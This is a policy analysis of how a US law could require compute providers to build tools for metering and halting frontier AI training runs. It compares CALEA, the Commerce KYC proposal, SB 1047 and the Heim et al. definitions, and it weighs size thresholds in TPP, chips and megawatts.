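> "Covered provider" means a person engaged in supplying accelerator time to users who use it to run software of their choosing or to direct the training of a model, to the extent that the accelerators supplied could together perform a substantial part of a frontier training run within 90 days. Supply includes supply within the same company. A person is not a covered provider merely because it offers storage, web hosting or access to a finished model.

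This definition would apply as soon as the law took effect, without any finding by an agency, whereas broadband stayed outside CALEA until the FCC ruled on it.

### Designating new classes

Some future suppliers will fit the purpose of the law but not its words. Their hardware may not count as an accelerator, for instance, or they may sell training in a way that nobody does now. To cover them, a compute mandate needs its own version of the SRP, a power to designate a new class of supplier by rule.

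Commerce is the natural agency to designate providers. It already classifies chips and assesses how data centers use them, but it also promotes American exports, which could make it reluctant to burden an industry it wants to grow. CALEA doesn't let the agencies that want coverage decide it themselves, so the Justice Department had to petition the FCC. A compute statute could likewise let the agencies that would seek halt orders request a designation but not make one.

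"The public interest" is too loose a standard for the decision. Congress could instead require the agency to find that suppliers in the class can provide a substantial part of a frontier run, that leaving them out would give developers a practical way around the mandate, and that they have enough control over the machines to comply. The agency would also have to weigh the drawbacks, including effects on competition and the security risk of the new controls. Heim and colleagues expect the competitive effect to be limited, because their proposal targets only providers that can support large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But the fixed cost of compliance would still be a heavier burden for a company just above the floor than for Google.

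CALEA's timetable would be far too slow. Broadband companies had to comply 38 months after the 2004 petition, long enough for a cluster of 20,000 H100s to complete about fifteen runs of 10^26 operations one after another. Commerce moved much faster, releasing its rule on November 16, 2026, and putting it into effect three days later, with comments open until January 19, 2027. Congress has exempted export-control rules from the usual requirement to take comments first. Data centers already serving the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster. A mandate to build new tools needs more preparation than a licensing rule, and taking comments first lets affected companies point out mistakes before they become expensive. A reasonable compromise might give the agency six months to decide on a petition, require it to look for gaps every year, and allow a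 temporary designation of up to a year when a large uncovered cluster is about to open.

Suppliers also need a way to find out whether the mandate covers them before they build. In the CALEA proceeding, the Justice Department wanted the FCC to require, or at least strongly encourage, companies unsure of their status to seek guidance well before launching a service. The telephone company Verizon objected that this would amount to requiring advance permission. The FCC (2006) agreed, citing a "chilling effect on innovation", and offered an optional expedited ruling instead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2006) noted that law enforcement agencies, as well as companies, could request these rulings. The innovation argument is weaker for very large clusters, which are few and take a long time to build. Requiring their owners to notify the agency before opening, without having to wait for permission,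 would add little burden.

Courts should be able to review each designation, and the statute should say whether a designation stays in force during review. The outcome will depend partly on how the statute words the power to designate. The D.C. Circuit upheld the broadband order partly because it read the SRP as an express delegation. Judge Edwards, dissenting, cited a decision in which the Supreme Court said Congress would not delegate a question of great economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion". The Supreme Court has since developed that idea into a general requirement of clear authorization. A clause that let Commerce add "such other suppliers as it considers appropriate" would invite a challenge. It would be easier to defend a clause that listed the required findings and said that they override the exclusions.

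Exemptions need limits too. Besides class exemptions, CALEA offers relief to individual companies that cannot reasonably comply, but the FCC made it hard to get. Each company had to file its own petition, pay a $5,200 fee, submit balance sheets, and show that outside contractors could not solve the problem affordably. The FCC also agreed to consider how many surveillance requests the company had received in the previous five years. Past requests would be a poor guide for compute, because a new cluster has none and a single run may be the one that matters.

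Developers could also use any published exemption to find suppliers outside the mandate. Only suppliers that will remain unable to support frontier training should therefore be exempt, and an exemption should lapse if the supplier expands. If a large supplier cannot afford to comply, financial help would be safer than an exemption because the mandated capability would still exist.

### A broad power or a closed list

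Congress could avoid all this by listing the covered types of supplier and giving no agency the power to add more. The main attraction is that a company could read the statute before investing and know whether it had to comply. Broad wording, like that of Canada's Bill C-22, makes this difficult. The bill would let the government require companies to install surveillance capabilities. According to the law professor Michael Geist, a critic of the bill, officials acknowledged that its language was broader than in any comparable country they had examined. *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) adds that the bill could reach AI services and gaming platforms with chat functions. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 6 on December 3, 2026, and returned it to the House of Commons with modest amendments (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*).

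Agencies can also reverse their own rules. Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty between those dates about which parts still applied. But a closed list can be unclear too. CALEA's text included the term "information services" from the start, and judges still disagreed about its meaning twelve years later.

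Protecting competition is a reason to prefer a general rule. A list that named the hyperscalers would impose costs on them but not on their newer rivals, and developers who wanted to avoid oversight would give those rivals extra business. The FCC similarly thought that singling out particular internet calling technologies would distort competition more than covering every interconnected service. Giving an agency the power to designate providers carries a different risk, because established companies could lobby it to burden a competitor or exempt themselves. Required findings and court review reduce that risk but don't remove it.

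A closed list can be slow to change because it depends on Congress, which nothing can oblige to update it. Congress never widened CALEA's definition, despite the FBI's campaign. The delegated power was also slow, but deadlines and a duty to look for gaps could correct much of that delay.

The better design is a general definition in the statute, with a size floor, and a narrow power for the agency to add suppliers that the definition misses. Congress should set a minimum size below which the agency can never designate a company, which would give small companies most of the certainty of a closed list. Large suppliers would have less certainty, but they can afford to ask for a ruling, and they are the ones a developer would need.

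## Choosing the company that carries the duty: existing legal definitions compared

The definition drafted above covers anyone "engaged in supplying accelerator time", but several companies at one site might fit that description. At Abilene, Crusoe built the campus and Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, so Crusoe and Oracle could each argue that the other supplies the compute. Three texts from 2024 define a compute provider by different roles. The Commerce Department chose the company that offers the service, California's legislature chose the company that operates the machines, and Heim and colleagues chose the legal entity that owns and operates the data center.

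### Commerce's proposal: whoever offers the service

Foreign hackers often rent American servers for an attack and then quickly move to new ones, which makes them hard to trace. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to help identify them, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have applied to US companies that sell Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), meaning rented computing on which customers run software they choose. These companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that were training a large AI model that could aid cyberattacks.

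The proposal defines an IaaS product as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the consumer run software "that is not predefined". The consumer typically controls the software but not most of the hardware. The definition covers both shared virtual servers and whole machines rented to one customer, regardless of how much maintenance the provider does, so almost any rented training cluster would fit.

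A provider is any "United States person" that offers such a product, so the duty falls on the company that contracts with the customer, even if another company runs the machines. American resellers therefore count as providers. Commerce planned to reach foreign resellers through their American suppliers, which would have had to ensure that the resellers verified their customers and to pass on the resellers' reports of large training runs.

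Most frontier training would have fallen outside these duties. A developer using its own cluster would have been exempt because it offers no product to a consumer. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers were exempt too. The largest gap was for domestic customers. Once a provider had verified that a customer and its beneficial owners (anyone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it) were all US persons, the provider had no further duties for that account. These limits suit a rule about foreign hackers, but a compute mandate with the same limits would miss most of what it was meant to cover.

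The proposal would have let Commerce order providers to refuse or restrict accounts linked to particular foreign persons or countries. It would not have required providers to build tools for measuring or halting a computing job, so it also was not a capability mandate.

### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, urged Commerce to withdraw the proposal, complaining that it did not define "predefined". On a broad reading, every blogging platform would be an IaaS provider and would have to check the identity of anyone starting a blog. The Motion Picture Association had already supported a broad reading, telling Commerce that the definition covered web hosting and domain name registration.

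Commerce's own explanation stretched the definition further, to include content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to readers; proxy services, which relay a user's traffic; and domain name resolution, which converts a web address into a numerical one. The coalition replied that customers generally cannot run their own programs on these services. It was right that Commerce's explanation doesn't match the text of the rule. Commerce had treated a customer's lack of control over the hardware as enough, but the text also requires that the customer be able to run software. The coalition also pointed out that Commerce had excluded domain registration but included resellers, so registrars might be covered for reselling the services of domain registries.

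The wording was so loose that nobody could say how many companies the rule would bind. Commerce's low estimate was 25, but it started its small-business analysis from roughly 1,800 telecommunications resellers. The coalition thought the closest match was a census category with more than 17,000 firms.

A size floor would remove most of this problem from a compute mandate. The phrase "to the extent that" would deal with a large cloud company that runs a content delivery network alongside its training clusters.

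The coalition's objection about customer data is harder to answer. Commerce wanted infrastructure owners and resellers to run the same identity checks, although often only the reseller knows who the customer is. Resellers guard that information as a business asset, and the coalition said that giving it to their suppliers would seriously harm their business. It wanted Commerce to divide the duties by each company's place in the supply chain. A compute mandate could do this by requiring the operator to meter and halt jobs and the contract holder to identify the customer. Both companies would then need to record a shared reference, such as an account number. Otherwise, the operator might receive an order naming a customer whose job it could not find.

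The coalition also doubted that identity checks would work. It cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. It also contrasted Commerce's estimate of $39 per check with a survey of global banks, which reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Neither objection applies well to frontier training. A hacker can do damage with one cheap server and a false name, but a customer renting 20,000 accelerators for ten weeks is spending tens of millions of dollars. That customer is much harder to disguise, and even a $4,500 check would be a trivial expense.

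The proposal responded to an earlier round of comments. Some commenters wanted the broadest possible definition, while others wanted to exempt companies that sell only software platforms or finished applications. Commerce chose wording that it called "expansive" but agreed to exclude foreign subsidiaries. It also offered to let resellers adopt their suppliers' identification procedures, which would save the resellers work without giving the suppliers any customer data.

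Commerce would normally have replied to the 2024 comments in a final rule, but by late 2026 it appears neither to have issued one nor to have withdrawn the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The proposal has since lost part of its legal basis. The reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers came from the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so finalizing those parts would probably require a new order. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 executive order, which a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists among the measures taken under the same national emergency.

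### SB 1047: whoever operates the cluster

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came much closer to a capability mandate. The version that both houses passed would have put duties on "a person that operates a computing cluster" when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this would mainly have meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

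The operator would have had to identify the customer and its source of payment, assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years in case the state's Attorney General asked for them. It would also have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The California Assembly's analysis mentioned only training, but the enrolled bill also covered models already in use.

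Of the three texts, SB 1047 is the closest to a CALEA for compute. But when Congress passed CALEA, wiretap statutes already specified who could order an interception and on what grounds. There was no obvious equivalent of those statutes for halting a training run. SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue over violations and seek an injunction, but it included no procedure for ordering a shutdown. It also had no equivalent of CALEA's safeguards against unauthorized interception.

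SB 1047 worded its shutdown duty loosely. CALEA requires a carrier to isolate one subscriber's communications, but SB 1047 did not require an operator to keep service running for its other customers, so a switch that cut off a whole data hall might have complied. The bill also did not require operators to measure how much computation a job had used. Because it required written procedures for "when a customer utilizes" enough compute, an operator could have argued that it needed no shutdown tool until such a customer arrived. A compute mandate should state that the tool must work before the cluster opens.

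The phrase "sufficient to train a covered model" sets no time limit, so on its own it would exclude almost no cluster. But the bill's definition of a cluster also required fast networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 50,500 H100s at their peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would have fallen below that minimum, although they could complete 10^26 operations in 73 days. The developer might still have had duties under the bill if the run cost more than $100 million, but the company running the machines would have had none.

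The cluster duties would not have covered colocation landlords or resellers that only handle sales, because they do not operate the machines. The bill also defined a "person" as nongovernmental, so the duties would not have covered a cluster that a public agency ran for itself.

A developer training on its own machines has no customer, so it would not have been covered either. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* accordingly describes the affected companies as those that "operate and rent out" a very large cluster. The bill dealt with in-house training separately, by requiring every developer of a covered model to build its own shutdown capability before training began. Both the developer and the cluster's operator could therefore have stopped a run on a large rented cluster, but only the developer could have stopped an in-house run, and it would have had the most to lose by doing so.

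The penalties were too small to worry operators much. A first violation of the cluster duties carried a fine of up to $50,000, which is 0.05% of the $100 million in compute that a model had to cost to be covered. Fines for related violations were capped at $10 million in total. The governor vetoed the bill, so none of this took effect.

### Heim and colleagues: the legal entity

Heim and colleagues offer a conceptual model that has no legal force, and they say it is not a policy blueprint ready for implementation. They focus on the legal entities that "own and operate data centers" rather than the physical sites. This is sensible for a capability mandate because a legal entity can employ the staff who would carry out an order, and a court can hold it responsible if they don't. A regulator can also add up its capacity across several sites.

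The paper's definition covers companies that supply compute to themselves, unlike Commerce's definition, which uses the word "offers", and SB 1047's, which uses the word "customer". It also leaves out small web hosts because it focuses on usage above a compute threshold.

Read literally, a statute covering companies that "own and operate" data centers would exclude a neocloud that leases its building. Any other company could escape the duty by selling its building and leasing it back. Heim and colleagues surely don't intend this, since elsewhere they describe compute providers more broadly as firms that make computing resources available for AI. Changing "and" to "or" would instead bind landlords with no control over individual jobs.

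A company could also put each of its clusters in a separate subsidiary, so that no single entity was large enough to be covered. SB 1047 partly addressed this by directing courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. But that remedy applies only after a violation, and it requires proof of why the companies chose their structure. It would be simpler to add up the capacity of all companies under common control from the start.

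The table applies the three definitions to five hypothetical suppliers, assuming that each group of H100s forms one fast network.

| Supplier | Commerce proposal | SB 1047 cluster duties | Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company renting 100,000 H100s to a US developer | A provider, but with few duties for a US customer | Covered | Covered |
| Cloud company renting 20,000 H100s to a US developer | A provider, but with few duties for a US customer | Not covered | Covered if above the chosen threshold |
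| Developer using its own 100,000 H100s | Not covered | Not covered, but has duties as a developer | Covered |
| US reseller with no machines | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Small US web host whose customers run their own software | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Commerce's proposal covers web hosts but not a developer with 100,000 H100s, and a compute mandate should do roughly the reverse. SB 1047 does better, but it leaves out some large clusters because its size threshold is high and its definition depends on there being a customer. Heim and colleagues' approach fits best if a test of who controls the machines replaces "own and operate."

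### Newer laws and bills

Two prominent measures since 2024 have focused on developers. One is SB 53, which California enacted in 2025. Its title is "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

The other is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban applies to any "person or entity" that develops or deploys such AI. The summary lists penalties for attempts to circumvent the ban or the pause, including up to 20 years in prison, but no duties for compute providers. A cloud company that knowingly helped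 a developer evade the pause might be punished under the circumvention clause, but, based on the summary, it would not have to build any means of noticing or stopping the work beforehand.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill's chances are poor in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. If it did pass, the new department would have to monitor frontier systems at every stage, including training. This monitoring would be far easier if operators could already meter large jobs, and a pause would be easier to enforce if they could halt them. A capability mandate could therefore support a ban as well as lighter regulation.

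### Company, facility, chip or workload

A legislature could attach the duty to a company, a facility, a chip or a workload. The table shows who would have to act in each case and how a developer or supplier might avoid the duty.

| Duty attaches to | Who must act | Easy ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The legal entity named in the definition | Divide clusters among affiliates; split ownership from operation |
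| Facility | The site's owner or operator | Spread machines over several smaller sites |
| Chip | The maker, seller or exporter | Use chips sold before the law, smuggled chips or unlisted hardware |
| Workload | Whoever runs a job above a set size | Misdescribe the job; divide it among providers |

Facilities are an attractive basis for a definition because they are hard to hide and slow to build, and an inspector can visit them. Some tests would identify them by their power supply. But it is hard to decide where one facility ends. SB 1047 counted machines as one cluster if they were "transitively connected" by fast links, so if hall A is linked to hall B and hall B to hall C, all three belong together. This stops a company from avoiding coverage just by putting a wall between machines. However, a company could have kept each hall below the threshold by using slower links between halls. A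 facility test also doesn't determine which of the companies at the site must build the tools.

A duty attached to the chip can follow the hardware through later sales, as it does under Commerce's November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement falls on the exporter or later transferor and applies even after someone has built the chip into a foreign-made product. But a company that has sold a chip ordinarily cannot meter or halt the jobs that run on it. Heim and colleagues consider oversight through compute providers more precise and adaptable than controls on physical chips, and they are clearly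 right when the duty is to meter and halt individual jobs.

A rule based on the workload would track the danger most closely and leave other operators alone, but the workload is also the easiest criterion to disguise. SB 1047 relied on the operator to assess what the customer intended, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. A developer trying to avoid oversight could lie, or divide a run between two operators so that neither saw enough computation to ask questions. SB 1047 required a fresh check each time a customer returned to the same operator for a large job, but had no way to combine that customer's use across operators. A duty triggered by the workload would also arrive too late for the operator to build the tools. Workload size is better used to decide when the authorities may issue an order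 than which operators must be ready for one.

The duty to build the tools has to rest on a company, since only a company can install them and respond to an order. It should be the operator, because the operator controls which jobs run. The regulator should judge its size by the accelerators that it and its affiliates control, including those at separate sites. Where another company holds the customer contract, that company needs a narrower duty to identify the customer and share the account reference. The draft definition could therefore begin:

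> "Covered provider" means a person that, alone or together with companies under common control, has administrative control of accelerators and supplies time on them to users who...

At Abilene, this wording would put the duty on Oracle if Oracle operates the machines, as cloud companies usually do. If OpenAI had full administrative control instead, the duty would fall on OpenAI, even though it owns neither the chips nor the building.

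## Setting the size at which a provider is covered

The draft definition applies to an operator whose accelerators could perform "a substantial part of a frontier training run within 90 days". Oracle would easily know that it is covered, but a mid-sized neocloud would need a numerical threshold to tell. Lawmakers have proposed thresholds in several units, and those thresholds differ by a factor of several thousand.

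### What each unit measures

| Unit | Who can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster speed, in operations per second | The operator, from chip specifications and network plans | The result depends on the precision of the arithmetic |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Anyone who knows the number and model of the chips | It leaves out memory and networking |
| Number of chips | The seller, owner or operator | A new chip may do the work of several old ones |
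| Megawatts | The electricity supplier or site owner | AI looks much like other heavy computing |
| Total operations in one customer's job | The operator roughly, the developer more exactly | Nobody knows the total until the job is well under way |

Most of the confusion about speed comes from precision, the number of bits used to store each number, which can be 16, 8 or sometimes 4. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a law that counts operations without fixing their bit length can be read in two ways, one twice as strict as the other. TPP mostly avoids the problem because it multiplies speed by bit length. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second or about 990 trillion 16-bit ones, and both work out at about 15,800 TPP.

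Newer chips may not follow this pattern. Vladimir_Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, puts Nvidia's Rubin chip at 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Export controls use a chip's highest rating, so a Rubin cluster would reach a TPP floor with less than half the 16-bit speed an H100 cluster would need.

Megawatts are the easiest unit for an outsider to check, since electricity suppliers already meter large sites. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and it found no published study of how often they would cause false alarms.

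The total for a single job is the hardest to verify. To convert chip-hours into operations, an operator must guess what share of the chips' rated speed the customer's program achieved. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant counters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. The developer usually knows its own total, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. But a regulator that relied on such figures would have to trust the company it might need to stop.

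TPP is the best of the five units for deciding who must build the tools. An operator can calculate its TPP from its own inventory before it has any customers, and an inspector can check the figure against purchase records.

### Existing thresholds on one scale

The November 2026 export rule's floor of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Together they can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, or 3.0 × 10^17 at 40% utilization. At the lower rate, the cluster would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as in the 73-day estimate for 20,000 H100s, would halve the time.

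Nvidia's newer B200 chip performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. About 333 B200s reach the floor, and they could do as much training in 90 days as the 760 H100s.

The floor is so low partly because Commerce was considering running models as well as training them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a level of computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. The rule also counts only the capacity that a data center provides to companies from the restricted countries, so a far larger site can stay below the floor. A compute mandate that used the same number would have to apply it to an operator's whole capacity.

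Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, introduced in July 2026, sets its threshold by electricity demand instead. It would require data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their water and electricity use, whether or not they do AI work, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). At about 1.45 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of servers and networking, 25 megawatts would power roughly 17,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer once cooling is counted. They could perform 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and reach 10^26 in about 170. If a B200 needs 2 kilowatts on the same basis, the site would hold 12,500 of them and reach 10^26 in about 103 days. A data center below a threshold set in megawatts can therefore do more computation with each generation of chips.

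The same bill has a second test, which decides who loses a tax break. It defines an "AI data center" as a facility with at least one graphics processing unit (GPU), of which at least 20% "is used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". One H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the one-GPU minimum excludes almost nobody. The 20% minimum could exclude the wrong sites. King & Spalding note that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%, which might refer to floor space, power or machines. If it means power, a 1,000-megawatt cloud campus that used 15% of its power for AI would fall outside the definition even though it had about 100,000 H100s. A compute mandate therefore needs an absolute amount, though a percentage may be good enough for a tax rule.

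Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI, set the threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and SB 1047 later adopted the same threshold. The order did not specify a bit length, so the threshold is about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about 101,000 in 16-bit.

Some proposed treaties set far lower thresholds. A 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, or about two ordinary servers. It would also cap training runs at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual threshold, which makes much smaller clusters relevant.

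The table converts these thresholds to a common basis, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. The last column shows how many suppliers, each just under the threshold, a developer would need to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days.

| Threshold | H100s | TPP | Time for 10^26 operations | Suppliers needed to stay under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 250,000 | 500 years | about 2,000 |
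| Export rule, 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 12 million | 10.5 years | 43 |
| S.5054, 25 megawatts | 17,000 | 270 million | 170 days | 2 |
| Order 14110, read as 8-bit | 50,500 | 800 million | 58 days | 1 |
| Order 14110, read as 16-bit | 101,000 | 1.6 billion | 29 days | 1 |

The order's threshold would be useless for a capability mandate, because a developer could complete a whole training run with one uncovered provider. A threshold of 25 megawatts would be only slightly better. At the export rule's threshold, a developer would have to split the run among dozens of companies to evade the mandate. Whether it could do that depends on how well training works across machines with many different owners.

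### How a fixed number goes out of date

Any threshold Congress sets will be too low or too high within a few years. As companies install more and faster chips, a fixed threshold covers more of them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of this "scope creep" in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so models that lawmakers meant to cover can fall below the threshold.

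Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated how fast the second change is happening in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability equals k × log F + b, where F is the computation used to train it, k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the training method. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or roughly six, each year.

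That figure is uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and Ho and colleagues distrust the family that produced the highest estimate. They also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs. Earlier estimates were lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain at about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold.

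Even the lower rate is a serious problem for a fixed floor. The table shows how many H100s could train, in 90 days, a model that matches one that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

| Years from now | If needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,500 | 32,500 |
| 1 | 10,800 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

A cluster at the export rule's floor could match today's 10^26 model in just over two years at the sixfold rate, or in about three and a half years at the threefold rate.

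There is already evidence that 10^26, the threshold the White House chose in 2023 to catch future models, is too high. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods. According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

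The 10^26 threshold may still have covered Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Vladimir_Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves room for them to have exceeded it. The same commenter guesses that the earlier Opus 4 models took about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute, half the previous guess. If that is roughly right, the cluster threshold in Order 14110 would have missed them even on its stricter reading. These are an outsider's guesses, though, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

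backslashN took the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. For a treaty meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of everyone's hands, that seems right, since the necessary cluster keeps shrinking. A mandate aimed at frontier training has an easier job, because the frontier moves too. Developers have tended to spend efficiency gains on better models rather than on smaller bills, and Ansari cites an estimate that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. The floor should follow the runs that produce the leading models of the day. It cannot also keep track of every older model that has become cheap to reproduce.

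Lawmakers have not settled whether to raise or lower thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and some researchers want to raise that line to 10^26, according to Ansari. The Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them. A formula would be risky while estimates of progress vary so much. A floor that fell sixfold every year would drop from 760 H100s to about 21 in two years. If the true rate were threefold, the floor should be about 84 at that point.

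An annual review is safer, provided that the reviewing agency can change the threshold. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by January 1, 2027. But the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. Under a compute mandate, the agency should be able to change the threshold itself, within limits set by Congress. It should base the decision on confidential figures from developers, since outsiders' estimates have been poor.

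### Computation that a training count leaves out

A floor based on training also depends on what counts as training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning follows it. Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, suggest how much reinforcement learning can add. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test conditions varied, so the exact gaps mean little, but a law that counted only pretraining would have missed whatever produced them. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

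Reinforcement learning is hard to measure from outside because much of the work is generating attempts at practice tasks, which uses the chips in the same way as answering customers' questions. According to Ansari, software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The software would probably struggle to distinguish the practice stage of a training run from running an ordinary chatbot.

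Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger one's output, raises a similar problem. The small model's training run may look modest because much of the computation went into the larger model earlier, perhaps on another company's machines. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate partly for this reason.

The remedy is to count every accelerator an operator controls, whatever it is doing. The operator then doesn't have to classify its customers' jobs, either. The measure is still imperfect, because TPP rates arithmetic, while generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. Reinforcement learning also relies on generating text, so a floor in TPP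 probably understates how quickly the capacity for it is growing. The agency could allow for this in its annual review more easily than Congress could write it into a formula.

### Adding up sites, affiliates and time

An operator just above the size threshold has an incentive to split into smaller entities. For buildings, the export rule counters this by adding up "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as also replicating data as a unified whole. This test is broader than the network-speed test in Order 14110 and SB 1047, so an operator could not escape it merely by installing slower cables. It is also vaguer, because most large cloud companies copy data and shift work between regions. Nearly all their sites might therefore count as linked, while an operator with two nearby halls could argue that it runs them separately. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the method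 of aggregation as key issues for industry comments.

A compute mandate can avoid arguments over which sites are linked by counting all of an operator's accelerators together. A developer can run successive stages of training at separate sites, so the lack of a fast link between them is weak evidence of safety. This rule would cover some companies whose chips are spread across dozens of small sites and could never work on one job. The agency could exempt these companies individually, but each would have to prove its case, since it knows its own network.

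The wording on affiliates needs similar care. The AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, limited where certain approved companies could install their chips. It counted chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. Read literally, this may omit sister companies (other subsidiaries of the same parent), and it omits leased machines. "Companies under common control" would cover sister companies better, and counting the chips that a company administers would cover leased machines.

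The Commerce Department recognized that different parties may own a data center, own its chips and control access to them. In guidance on the Diffusion Rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security told the owner of the chips to apply for approval, which suited a rule about where chips went. Under the same guidance, each approved shipment counted against either a country's allowance or a company's, but not both. A mandate should likewise assign each accelerator to one operator so that the regulator doesn't count any chip twice.

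A size threshold based on annual deliveries can overlook what a provider accumulates over time. One exception in the Diffusion Rule let exporters ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to each recipient without a license, Export Compliance Daily reported. Because the allowance ran by calendar year, a recipient could have taken 1,700 in December and another 1,700 in January, and could have had 8,500 after five years. Recipients had to notify Commerce when they reached the annual limit, according to JD Supra, but the limit still applied to deliveries rather than to a recipient's total computing capacity.

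A capability mandate should cover operators based on their installed capacity. The agency should use the highest figure for any day in the past year, so that no operator can avoid coverage by switching off machines for an annual count. It should also include capacity that the operator has contracted to bring online within the next six months, because the required tools have to work from the day that capacity comes online.

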